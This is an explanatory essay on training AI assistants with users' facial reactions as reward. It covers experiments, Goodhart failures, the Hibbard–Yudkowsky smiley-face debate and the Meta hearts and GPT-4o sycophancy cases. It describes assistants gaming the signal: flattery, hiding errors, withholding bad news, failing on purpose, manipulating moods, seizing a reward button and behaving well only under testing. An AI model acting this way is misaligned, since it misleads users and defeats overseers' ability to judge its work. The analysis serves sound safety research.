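This method ranked the objects significantly better than chance on sessions left out of training, though those sessions came from the same 17 people as the training data. Single gestures barely distinguished the $1 loss from the $5 loss. A user's frown might likewise not show an assistant whether its answer contained a typo or a mistake that would cost the user money.

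The taxi then learned from live reactions. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers ran this test informally in their homes with ten unpaid friends. The taxi revised its estimates as each viewer reacted, and drove according to the likeliest ranking. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a random policy would. In seven, the rankings with the highest final probability led to the best driving. The method succeeded with new people, but the problem was small. The taxi mainly had to find out which of three kinds of object to collect, so a guess would be right a third of the time.

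The mapping also worked for a robot arm that sorted drinks cans from other objects. The researchers filmed fourteen of the original viewers as they watched the arm carry out set movements, then averaged the mapping's scores across viewers. These averages ranked the eight movements in much the same order as the rewards the movements had earned (τ = 0.70). This shows that a mapping can transfer to a new task, at least for people whose reactions it was trained on.

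### Which seconds to use

In the taxi experiment, reactions were likely to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Viewers could see the taxi heading for a parked car, so some reacted early. Frowns and nods most often began about 1.5 seconds after the event. Cui and colleagues' best mapping used only video from the event onward. This window misses the start of early reactions but also excludes many reactions to the previous event.

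Longer events need longer windows. The robot arm's movements lasted up to 20 seconds, so the researchers averaged the scores over the whole movement.

Reading an answer has no such clear events. A paragraph may appear on the screen half a minute before the user reaches it, so its timing is a poor guide to when the user reacts. At 240 words a minute, a reader covers about 26 words in the 6.4 seconds over which taxi viewers' reactions began. Timing could at best link a frown to a sentence or two, and only if the software knew where the user was reading.

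The developer should also leave out moments when the user is doing something else. For some of their gaze and mouse-movement measures, Chang and colleagues excluded periods when users seemed to be rating answers or typing the next question. A face-reading assistant needs a similar filter because software can mistake looking down at the keyboard for a frown.

### Credit assignment

A developer could score the whole answer by the user's reaction. If the third of six paragraphs caused a frown, training would make all six slightly less likely. Reactions to other answers would eventually show that the other five were harmless. This approach needs more data but doesn't require knowing where the user was looking.

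TAMER, the method that Li and colleagues used to train Mario, assigns credit more finely. Knox and Stone designed it for key presses. It spreads each piece of feedback over recent events according to how long people usually take to respond. If *f*(*x*) is the probability density of a delay of *x* seconds, then something that happened between *a* and *b* seconds before the feedback receives this share of the credit:

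*c* = ∫ₐᵇ *f*(*x*) d*x*

Suppose 20% of frowns come within one second of their cause, 65% after one to three seconds, and 15% after three to five. If the software scores a frown as −1, the sentence the user read in the second before the frown receives −0.20, the one read one to three seconds before it receives −0.65, and the one read three to five seconds before it receives −0.15. TAMER adds up the credit for each action and trains a model to predict the total.

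This formula gives no credit to anything that comes after the reaction. If the user groaned on noticing a huge table further down the page, TAMER would penalize the sentences above it. A developer could extend *f* to cover early reactions, but would then have to spread the penalty for each frown over more of the text.

Webcam gaze tracking could help identify which sentence caused a frown, but users in Chang and colleagues' study had to calibrate the tracker at the start of every session, and the website displayed the text in a large font to make tracking more accurate. The users' eyes also moved back and forth across the answers, so a user who frowns while looking at the first paragraph may have gone back to it because the third made no sense.

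Reactions unrelated to the answer are the hardest to handle. Cui and colleagues had viewers sit in an isolated room and watch only the taxi or the robot, and left such reactions to future work. A developer could discard reactions that occur while the user is looking away, or count only those that recur when many people read the same passage, since distractions such as a colleague's message come at different moments for different users. Counting only recurring reactions would work for standard text such as a safety warning, but an explanation of one user's spreadsheet would have too few readers.

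### Immediate reward or long-run value

An answer can make a user frown at first and smile later. Suppose a tutoring assistant gives a hint and the student frowns, which scores −0.5. Two turns later the student solves the problem and smiles, which scores +1. If the assistant gives away the solution instead, it scores +0.2 and nothing afterwards. When the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate score counts, so the assistant learns to give away solutions. When γ is 0.9, the hint is worth −0.5 + 0.9² × 1 = 0.31, which is more than 0.2, so the assistant learns to give hints.

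Li and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0, so their agent considered only immediate reward. This is reasonable when the person giving feedback has already considered where an action will lead, as someone training an agent to play Mario might. A student's spontaneous wince at a hint is less likely to reflect what they will understand ten minutes later. Veeriah and colleagues instead used long-run value, training their system to predict future button presses from the user's current expression.

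But long-run value is hard to learn from faces. Cui and colleagues tried to predict several measures of it, including how much the taxi could expect to earn after an action and how much better that action was than the alternatives. None of their predictions beat simply guessing the average. They suspect this was partly because neighbouring moments of video look almost the same but can have different labels. An assistant that produces several words a second would face the same problem.

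Developers who add up scores over a conversation should also be careful when most scores are positive, because longer conversations then tend to score higher. If each turn scores about 0.2, a ten-turn conversation scores twice as much as one that solves the problem in five. Subtracting the user's usual score per turn would remove most of this advantage.

Reactions may also depend on what the user expected. Li and colleagues describe a method by MacGlashan and others, which assumes that people praise a good action less as it becomes routine. On this assumption, feedback measures the advantage of an action:

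*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *Q* is the expected return after the action, and *V* is the expected return from the system's usual behaviour. A user may smile the first time the assistant repairs a formula and show no reaction the fiftieth time. If the developer treated smiles as a measure of absolute quality, the assistant would appear to have got worse.

### One mapping or one per person

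A shared mapping, trained on everyone's reactions, can work for new users immediately. Li and colleagues' accuracies of 66% to 78% and the live taxi sessions both involved people whose faces the software had not been trained on. But Cui and colleagues' mapping generally did badly for the viewers the six researchers had found hard to read, so other people's data may not help when someone's face shows little.

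Cui and colleagues expect that training on a particular user would improve the mapping, and that it could protect groups who are rare in the shared data. However, this training needs known rewards for each user, and these are scarce. Learning can also be slow when the data come from one person. In the preschool study, the robot learned a separate policy for each child, and these policies were still changing after seven short sessions. Personalisation may not always help, either. When Chang and colleagues gave their software data on which of the five most active users had made a choice, its predictions did not improve.

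A compromise is to share the mapping but adjust its input to each person:

*r* = *g*((*x* − μ) / σ)

Here *x* is the measured reaction, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of that user's reactions, and *g* is the shared mapping. Suppose a reserved user's smile score averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a cheerful user's averages 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.20. A score of 0.15 from the reserved user counts the same as 0.80 from the cheerful one. But if a user's face hardly moves, dividing by a tiny σ would magnify measurement errors.

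The adjustment also has to change over time. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) analysed recordings of 72 people who played six games of Space Invaders with a robot teammate. When the robot crossed to their side of the screen to help, their faces moved more in the third and fourth games than in the fifth and sixth. The robot helped at different points in the later games, which may explain part of the drop. But expressiveness also fell slightly over time among 40 people who posed for a robot photographer.

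In Jaques and colleagues' study, viewers looked sadder and less concentrated the more sketches they had seen. Likewise, a difference between a new user's reactions and those of someone who has used the assistant for a year might have little to do with its answers. It is safer to compare each reaction with the same user's recent ones, and to show competing versions of the assistant in random order.

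### From games to written answers

These experiments show that facial reactions can guide learning, but the conditions were unusually favorable because the people watching could see success and failure. They could see whether a taxi hit a parked car, and anyone can judge whether a drawing looks like a crab. Cui and colleagues' derivation, which uses Bayes' rule, assumes that the person observes the reward. That assumption fails when a user reads a plausible but false explanation and doesn't realize it is false.

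The viewers also paid close attention. Cui and colleagues' original participants had money at stake, and Li and colleagues' visitors were there to train Mario. But someone asking an assistant about a spreadsheet is thinking about the spreadsheet, and may hardly react to the assistant.

Training in these experiments was short and involved few choices. The taxi had six possible rankings, visitors trained Mario for at most 15 minutes, and Jaques and colleagues trained on one set of 334 sketches. None of the experiments optimised for facial reactions over months and then checked the quality of the output. A language model can vary its tone, length and content in far more ways than a taxi can vary its route, so early success in a small task is weak evidence of how prolonged training would affect one.

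Cui and colleagues' method of paying viewers could still help a developer build a reaction mapping. Volunteers might watch an assistant book train tickets or fill in a form, and earn money for each step it completes correctly. They would see the result of each step, much as the taxi viewers did. The method would work less well for written explanations, unless the volunteers knew enough to recognise the right answer.

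### Recent alternatives

A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trained a language model on users' facial reactions. Some researchers have used other signals. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) uses brain signals instead of button presses and comparisons, which it argues demand too much of people and interrupt their interaction with a robot.

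Chang and colleagues' work on mouse and gaze data is closer to the proposal, but their reward model needs those data as input, so it can score only answers that someone has read. The developer would have to record users reading new answers in every new round of training. Jaques and colleagues avoided this by predicting reactions from the drawings themselves. An assistant's developer could do the same by training a reward model to predict facial scores from an answer's text.

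Another option is to put facial reactions in the prompt instead of using them as a reward. In *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring*, Feng, Fleig and colleagues (2026) converted a student's action units into phrases such as "slightly knits eyebrows" and added them to the tutor's prompt. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 960 simulated lessons. A language model played the student and chose its expressions from videos of people posing. Tutors that received the descriptions responded with more empathy to the student's expression than tutors that had only the text, and their explanations were no less clear.

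The study did not use spontaneous expressions or measure what real students learned. But its design limits the damage from a misread face. If the software mistakes concentration for displeasure, the tutor may give one unnecessary reassurance, whereas the same mistake in a reward signal could affect the answers every user receives.

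## How training can raise the reaction and lower the quality

Training an assistant to produce favorable facial reactions could go wrong even if the software measured every smile correctly, because training changes the answers that people are smiling at. An assistant rewarded for smiles may learn to fix more spreadsheet formulas, or it may learn to joke more when it can't fix them.

### Four ways the connection can break

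*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four different failures that the law covers. They often occur together. In the paper's setup, a regulator cares about a goal, G, but can act only on a measurement, M. For a face-reading assistant, G is the quality of the answer and M is the smile score.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for the highest measured score also selects for luck. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 versions of a common answer, shows each to 50 people and keeps the version with the highest average smile score. The versions' true scores vary with quality, with a standard deviation of 0.02, while individual reactions vary with a standard deviation of 0.25. The winner will typically score about 0.13 above average, but only about 0.03 of that comes from quality. The rest is luck, such as an unusually cheerful group of 50.

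The developer still gains something, because the winning version is better than the average one. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to correct for, because a developer can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a high score.

Random error does more damage when it produces rare, enormous scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measurement M as G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. If the errors are normally distributed, the effect is very weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, M and G become negatively correlated among the highest values of M. For example, a formula that gives a six-person company a payroll of nine trillion dollars might get more laughter than any correct answer. If such mistakes were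 more common than brilliant explanations, they would make up most of the highest-scoring answers. A fixed maximum for the facial score limits this problem by capping how much one laugh can count.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the answers outside the range in which M tracked G. Suppose the assistant's tone varies a little, and slightly friendlier answers tend to be slightly better and get a few more smiles. A reward model fitted to those answers would score friendlier answers higher. Training could then add friendliness until every answer opened with three jokes and the user had trouble finding the formula.

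Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons for failures like this. The developer may have fitted too simple a model, such as a straight line to a relationship that curves downward outside the observed range. Or the relationship itself may change beyond some point, as it would if mild smiles came from satisfaction but broad ones mostly from laughter. According to *Embedded Agency*, extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the system's behaviour changes sharply, and typical outputs don't show the problem.

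Causal Goodhart happens when changing a cause of the metric (M) does not produce a matching change in the goal (G). A user's face responds to how good an answer seems. An assistant that learns to sound more certain makes its answers seem better without improving them, and once every answer sounds certain, users' satisfaction is a poor guide to correctness. A joke bypasses even perceived quality, because it changes the user's expression whatever they think of the answer.

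Manheim and Garrabrant also describe interventions on a shared cause of M and G. For example, easy questions tend to get good answers and leave users relaxed, so an assistant could raise its score by steering people toward them. People with hard questions would get less help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from ordinary reward models. Informative answers tend to be long, so long answers may tend to be better, but a policy does not become more informative just by learning to write longer answers.

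In adversarial Goodhart, someone else with different aims exploits the measure. Users who dislike safety warnings could frown at every one until the assistant stopped giving them, and a company's staff could grin whenever it recommended the company's products. Manheim and Garrabrant include the cobra effect in this category. It is named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. An assistant might similarly create small problems for users and earn smiles by solving them.

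*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that it is defined in terms of agents while the other categories are defined statistically. The objection has some force here, because it is unclear when a trained policy counts as an agent with aims of its own. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says that adversarial behaviour was not expected from the models it tested, because they were too weak, and warns that its results might not hold for more capable systems.

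### A worked example

A small model shows how quality can fall even when smiles were a good guide to it before training. Suppose each answer contains some effort on substance, *e*, and some warmth, *w*, both measured from the assistant's current average. Substance makes an answer better. Warmth makes it worse, because compliments and chat take the place of checks and caveats:

Q = *e* − *w*

Users react a little to quality and more strongly to warmth:

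R = 0.2Q + 0.6*w* = 0.2*e* + 0.4*w*

Before training, the answers differ mainly in substance. The standard deviation of *e* is 1, that of *w* is 0.3, and the two vary independently. The correlation between reaction and quality is then:

(0.2 × 1² − 0.4 × 0.3²) / (0.233 × 1.044) ≈ 0.67

where 0.233 and 1.044 are the standard deviations of R and Q. If each reaction also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, the correlation drops to about 0.34. Either figure would encourage a developer, who could pool many reactions to bring the lower one back toward 0.67.

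The developer now trains the assistant to maximise R. To represent a limited amount of training, let the average answer move a total distance of 1, so that *e*² + *w*² = 1. Warmth has twice as much effect on R as substance does, so the move that raises R most has twice as much warmth as substance, with *e* = 0.45 and *w* = 0.89. The average reaction rises by 0.45 and the average quality falls by the same amount.

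The table compares this result with two alternatives. In the first, the developer trains the assistant on quality itself, which would require a way to measure it. In the second, the developer leaves the assistant unchanged, has it write 20 answers to each question, and keeps the one with the highest R, measured without noise.

| What the developer does | Substance, *e* | Warmth, *w* | Change in reaction | Change in quality |
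|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on reactions | 0.45 | 0.89 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| Trains on quality | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.14 | +1.41 |
| Keeps the best of 20 existing answers | 1.60 | 0.29 | +0.44 | +1.31 |

Keeping the best of 20 answers raises the reaction almost as much as training does, but it also greatly improves quality. This method only chooses among answers the assistant already writes, which differ far more in substance than in warmth. Training can produce new kinds of answers. Before training, only about one answer in 700 had a warmth of 0.89 or more, so the correlation of 0.67 came almost entirely from answers unlike the ones that training produced.

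Collecting more reactions would not prevent the fall in quality. It would only help training find the warm answers sooner.

The result depends on the model's assumptions. If warmth did no harm, so that Q = *e*, training on reactions would improve quality by 0.32, out of a possible gain of 1. The limit on training also treats warmth and substance as equally easy to change. Quality would rise if the same amount of training could move warmth less than about 0.71 times as far as substance, which is why penalties for departing from the original answers can help. Without such a penalty, warmth is probably easier to change, since one sentence of instructions can make a language model friendlier but rarely makes it much better at spreadsheets.

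A strong correlation between reaction and quality before training therefore does not justify optimising the reaction, because the assistant may learn to give answers unlike the ones on which the correlation was measured. Quality may still improve. It seems to have improved when Jaques and colleagues trained a drawing network on viewers' expressions, since people preferred the new drawings. But a developer can only tell by measuring quality separately during training.

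### Ways to provoke a reaction

Many things besides the quality of a response can change a user's facial expression. The table lists some that a system might learn to use, with the closest evidence for each. "Inferred" means that nobody appears to have observed a system learning to use that method from facial reactions.

| Way to raise the score | Closest evidence | Learned from faces? |
|---|---|---|
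| Charm and jokes | A robot's scripted listening sounds more than doubled people's facial engagement | Partly: a robot in preschools learned which responses pleased children |
| Flattery | ChatGPT became more flattering after an update that added a reward based on thumbs ratings | Inferred |
| Smiles that invite smiles | A drawing network began to draw smiling cats | Observed, though the cause is uncertain |
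| Hiding errors | Simulated customers thanked an assistant for failed requests | Inferred |
| Avoiding hard truths | A reward model trained on hearts gave some proper refusals lower scores | Inferred |
| Fooling the detector | Speech and head position can distort the measurements | Inferred |
| Changing moods or habits | Action-based film recommendations increased browsing but not satisfaction | Inferred |
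| Driving away unhappy users | None | Inferred |
| Performing worse | Some people may give more feedback to a program that misbehaves | Inferred; researchers programmed the misbehaviour |

Jokes do little harm alongside a correct answer, but they are more of a problem when the assistant has no correct answer, because the user's smile makes up for the failure in the reward. Flattery can also change what users believe. Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound may smile at the assistant's praise and then borrow money because of it. An assistant with an animated face could get smiles more directly by smiling at users first.

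An assistant could earn especially high rewards by hiding errors. In a spreadsheet, for example, the IFERROR function can replace an error message with a zero. If the assistant wraps a broken formula in IFERROR, the formula is still broken, but the user no longer sees an error message that might make them frown.

Suppose a share *p* of the answers are wrong, users notice a share *d* of those errors, and noticing an error lowers the smile score by Δ. Leaving aside correct answers that users doubt, errors cost the assistant this much reward per answer, on average:

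*p* × *d* × Δ

If 20% of answers are wrong, users notice half of the errors, and each noticed error lowers the reward by Δ = 0.10, then errors lower the average reward by 0.01. Halving the number of errors would reduce that loss to 0.005, and so would halving the share that users notice. The reward therefore doesn't favor fewer errors over less noticeable ones. On difficult questions, making errors less noticeable may well be easier than avoiding them.

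The assistant could also get a better reaction by keeping quiet about bad news. A user who asks for help with a chart of rising sales may not want to hear that costs are rising faster. An assistant that only improves the chart avoids a frown, and the user may never connect a later cash shortage with the conversation.

An assistant can learn to fool the detector without understanding how it works. Saying a long "ee" stretches the lips, so software might score it as a slight smile. If a voice assistant happened to ask questions that people answer with "ee" words, those questions would earn more reward, and training would make them more common. The developer might see a rising smile score and a harmless change in wording, with no obvious reason to connect them.

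Changing someone's mood or habits takes longer. An assistant might learn to ask about the user's weekend before starting work, because a cheerful user smiles more at everything that follows. Training favours this more when the discount factor γ is high, because the assistant then gets credit for the later smiles that come from improving the user's mood or getting them into the habit of returning for a chat. A developer who raises γ so that a tutor learns to give hints also has to watch for manipulation.

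The average score can also rise because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 80 cheerful users have an average smile score of 0.40 and 20 dissatisfied users have an average of 0.05. The overall average is 0.33. If the dissatisfied users stop using the assistant, the average rises to 0.40 although nobody is happier. A developer should therefore keep counting users who leave.

### Getting attention by doing worse

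An assistant might even get more feedback by performing badly. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had students train a program to play Tetris using approval and disapproval keys. One version always chose the move it predicted the trainer would like best. The researchers programmed another version to choose worse moves when its trainer's feedback became less frequent, because they suspected this would prompt the trainer to give more. A comparison version also chose worse moves at times, but based on how often a different student gave feedback.

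Among all 79 students, the rate of feedback did not differ significantly between the versions. A second analysis included only successful trainers, because bad moves stand out only when a program usually plays well. Among them, the 10 students whose program reacted to them gave more feedback than the 16 whose program always tried its best, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The program that always tried its best learned to play significantly better than either of the others.

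Li and colleagues say the experiment shows that an agent can get more feedback by performing worse. That reasonably describes the successful trainers, but the evidence is weak, and the program had not learned the tactic on its own.

A system trained on smiles might learn to fail occasionally if users barely react to routine success. Suppose each routine repair of a formula scores 0.05. A failed repair scores −0.10, but the user's relief when the next attempt works scores 0.30. Two routine repairs earn 0.10, while a failure followed by a repair earns 0.20. Training would then favour the failure, even though it wastes the user's time.

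If the reward is based on changes in the user's expression and the developer counts every change, the assistant gains nothing by upsetting the user, because the fall cancels out the later rise. But Li and colleagues describe a chess-playing robot companion for children whose reward was the change in a child's estimated mood from before an empathic response to after it. A more capable system with that reward could benefit from upsetting the child beforehand. There is no sign that this robot did so, and an early study with 40 children found that its empathic behaviour had a positive effect.

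### Hibbard's proposal for intelligent machines

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, suggested training machines on people's facial expressions as a way to protect people from machines far more intelligent than they are. He thought that rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics would always be ambiguous and that a very intelligent machine might find loopholes in them, so he wanted to give machines good motives instead.

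In his plan, relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as fixed values. Human happiness would reinforce the more intelligent machines' behaviour, and unhappiness would discourage it.

Hibbard proposed using more than smiles. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and their values could include measures of well-being such as health and wealth. He warned against reducing those values to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. An assistant can similarly raise its average smile score by driving away dissatisfied users. Hibbard's model was a mother's love for her children, in which she values each child and gives her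 love where it is needed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wrote about the dangers of advanced AI, objected in an email exchange in 2003. He argued that a machine that valued outward signs of happiness could get them from a drug or from vast numbers of tiny mannequins. In his view, the machine would seem to work well until it had the power to replace people.

Hibbard's reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), distinguished an intelligent mind from a machine that only responds to immediate rewards. Hibbard argued that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world and learn that happiness depends on things such as friends, freedom and meaningful work. As an example, he wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

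Hibbard's example shows that a mind can have a simple source of pleasure without pursuing it destructively. But he also had other reasons to care about his wife, and he could not assume that a machine trained on signs of happiness would have such reasons too.

### Tiny smiley faces

The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used Hibbard's proposal as an example of a technical failure. He asked whether a very powerful machine with such values might fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

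In *Re: Two draft papers*, a 2006 email to Yudkowsky, Hibbard answered that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do and would certainly not be fooled by tiny pictures. His *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it required a machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face.

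Yudkowsky (2006), in a reply with the same subject line, said this misunderstood the problem. People call a machine foolish when it does something they did not want, but a machine that follows its own training has no reason to consider what they wanted. In a longer email that June, Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that any such machine could tell the pictures from the faces, but said the question was which it would count as good.

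He illustrated this with a training set in which the positive examples are human smiles and the negative ones are dogs, cats, boats and cars. A rule that counts only smiling people fits these examples perfectly, but so does a rule that counts anything shaped like a smile. The two rules give different results only for things missing from the training data, such as molecular smileys. More intelligence would help the machine apply either rule, but not work out which one the programmers meant.

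Yudkowsky also used a story about an army neural network that seemed to recognise camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days. In a later essay, *Magical Categories*, he admitted that he had never found an original source for the story, so it is best treated as a parable.

In his final email of the exchange, Hibbard (2006) pointed out that people already agree on classifications well enough to understand one another. A machine could learn to agree with them if agreement reinforced its learning. He had proposed such a design in 2004, in which one set of processes would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, with people's agreement as the reward. Another set would learn how to behave, with happiness as the reward. By 2006, he rejected the fixed recognition in his 2001 plan.

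This was an improvement, because people could correct the machine's idea of happiness when it met something new. But in his longer email, Yudkowsky had already objected that a machine could fake agreement too, perhaps by building tiny speakers that chirped approval. Continued correction helps only while the machine depends on real people to provide it.

*Magical Categories* adds an objection that applies even if the machine recognizes smiles perfectly. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one could fix people's faces in permanent smiles and make copies of those faces. Better recognition would not prevent this, because the faces would be real human faces.

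Hibbard eventually accepted a version of this objection. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he wrote that his 2001 proposal might lead machines to alter people to make them express more happiness. One illustration shows a machine that first earns reward by helping someone, then operates on the person's brain so that the reward arrives whether or not the machine helps. He suggested judging future outcomes by people's current values, so that a machine could not benefit from changing them.

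Hibbard was therefore right that a system powerful enough to rebuild a galaxy could tell a picture from a person, and any argument that assumes it couldn't is a poor one. He was also right that a machine could learn a great deal about what people mean from their agreement with one another. Yudkowsky was right that this knowledge does not determine what the machine pursues. His argument shows that the training examples do not rule out the dangerous outcome, but it does not show that the outcome will happen.

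A language model may be able to explain the difference between a satisfied user and one who is laughing at its mistake. But if both users' smiles earn the same reward, training can still make the mistake more common.

### Whether a system comes to want its reward

Yudkowsky's scenario assumes that the machine ends up pursuing something close to what earned it reward. In 2022, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, debated that assumption by asking what a robot trained on a person's smiles would pursue. In their example, the person watches the robot through a webcam and presses a reward button whenever it makes them smile. Training continues until the robot is generally intelligent.

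Some contributors thought two familiar predictions were too confident: that the robot would seize the button and press it forever, and that it would paralyse the person's face into a smile. They argued that reward strengthens whatever processes inside the robot led to it, and that those processes need not include a desire for reward or for smiles. The robot might end up with many habits that apply in particular situations, such as telling a joke when someone is nearby. People learn partly through reward circuits in their brains, and most do not devote their lives to stimulating those circuits.

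Their opponents replied that training tends to favour compact solutions. A robot that has to cope with many situations could store a separate habit for each, but storing one goal and a general method for achieving it might take less machinery. The sceptics answered that a general method can serve many goals, with the situation determining which one applies. They also doubted that the neural networks people actually train tend towards a single simple goal.

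A robot built on a language model would already have read about reward buttons and machines that seize them, so it might guess that it was in such a situation and try to press the button. Knowing how to get reward is different from wanting it, as the sceptics pointed out, but the knowledge makes the robot more likely to try. A single success would bring a large reward, which could be enough for training to reinforce the behaviour.

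*Reward button alignment* considers what would happen if developers made a very capable system want someone to press its reward button. The system would work hard at whatever tasks led to a press. It would also want to take control of the button and get rid of anyone who might turn it off. The essay calls this a terrible plan but argues that people will be tempted to try it.

The sceptics are right that the outcome is uncertain. Training a system on smiles does not show that it will value smiles, and predicting that it will paralyse faces requires evidence about how its motives develop. But some people who had used the smiley-face example said they never meant it as a prediction, only that nobody knew how to rule out something equally bad. Their argument is stronger here, because habits learned from smiles could also be harmful, and nobody could say in advance which habits would form. Developers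 have since caught models gaming the tests that score them, so the possibility that a system will pursue its score is not just theoretical.

The disagreement matters most for systems that can take control of their own reward. But in the worked example, quality falls even though the model includes no desires. An assistant that merely tends to joke when it is unsure could earn more smiles while giving worse answers.

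How much a developer can learn from testing also depends on whether the system has a habit of joking or a plan to get smiles by any means. The habit would show up in ordinary conversations, where the developer could count the jokes, but a system with such a plan might behave differently during tests. In a comment under *Magical Categories*, one reader suggested that a weak machine with this goal would avoid producing smiles in disturbing ways, to convince its programmers that it had understood what they really wanted. Good behaviour in early tests would therefore be much less reassuring about such a machine than about the joking assistant.

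## What happened when assistants were trained on user reactions

Companies and researchers have already trained language models on user reactions other than facial expressions. In the cases below, users pressed buttons, typed or spoke, and in several experiments another language model simulated the user. Each result therefore applies to facial reactions only if its cause would also be present in a facial signal.

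### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues at Meta ran the largest of these experiments. Users could give one of the chatbot's messages a heart by holding a finger on it and picking the heart icon. They did this mostly in certain kinds of conversation, such as companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often to end a chat that had gone well.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave them tended to come back. When the share of first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a new user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The odds were 5% higher for the same increase in thumbs-up ratings and 7% lower for the same increase in thumbs-down ratings. Some people may have liked the chatbot from the start, so this doesn't show that better answers caused either the hearts or the return visits.

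The reward model predicted hearts well. Given one message that had received a heart and one that had not, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts when real users tried those versions.

Han and colleagues took a public collection of paired answers, removed one answer from each pair, and trained a reward model on the rest. It was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than a model trained on the full pairs. A reward model for smiles might do as well, because facial data would also record one reaction to one answer, with no second answer to compare.

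The correlation of 0.95 is between predicted and actual hearts, so it doesn't measure answer quality. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. A model that predicted smiles just as accurately could be equally poor at detecting whether a spreadsheet formula works.

They then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3. All three used a reward that gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. The versions differed in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

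| | No reward for hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to prompts designed to provoke them | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so an increase of 28% means about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000. The smaller increase is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues report that helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. Those scores came from another reward model and have no natural units, so a 16% fall does not mean that answers were 16% less useful.

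The paper's introduction describes an increase of up to 28% in hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but helpfulness fell more in the version with that increase. The version with a weight of 0.1 is better evidence that a developer can reward user reactions with only a modest loss of helpfulness.

The chatbots trained on hearts became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also learned to say goodbye; messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it replied with a goodbye, and it did so again each time the user typed more.

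A facial signal might have prevented the goodbyes. They came from a habit specific to the heart button, which people used to end a conversation. The training data also treated a message without a heart as a negative example, whether the user was content or annoyed. Someone who asked a question and got a farewell would probably frown, and a camera could record that.

The cheerful tone is more likely to carry over to training on facial reactions, because friendliness can change people's expressions directly. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Few people send a heart in response to a spreadsheet formula, but a camera could record their expressions while they read one. Facial reactions would therefore give a developer evidence about many more kinds of task, and would also reward friendliness in tasks where hearts had little influence.

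### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions that Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that several changes, including this one, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

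This account is only moderate evidence against rewards based on user reactions. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it published no experiment that separated the effects. It also gave no figures for how much more the model flattered people. Still, the company had access to every detail of the training and named the thumbs ratings as a likely contributor.

OpenAI's failure to catch the problem is at least as relevant to facial reactions as the problem's cause. Before release, the company tested the new model on a small number of users and got good results from their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used ChatGPT. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model because users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

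A test of this kind cannot expose a model that has learned to please people, because the model passes by pleasing them. A company would have the same problem if it trained an assistant on smiles and then approved new versions by counting smiles. In its first announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A facial signal could be worse than thumbs ratings in this respect, because many facial reactions come within seconds, while a thumbs rating can at least follow a minute's thought.

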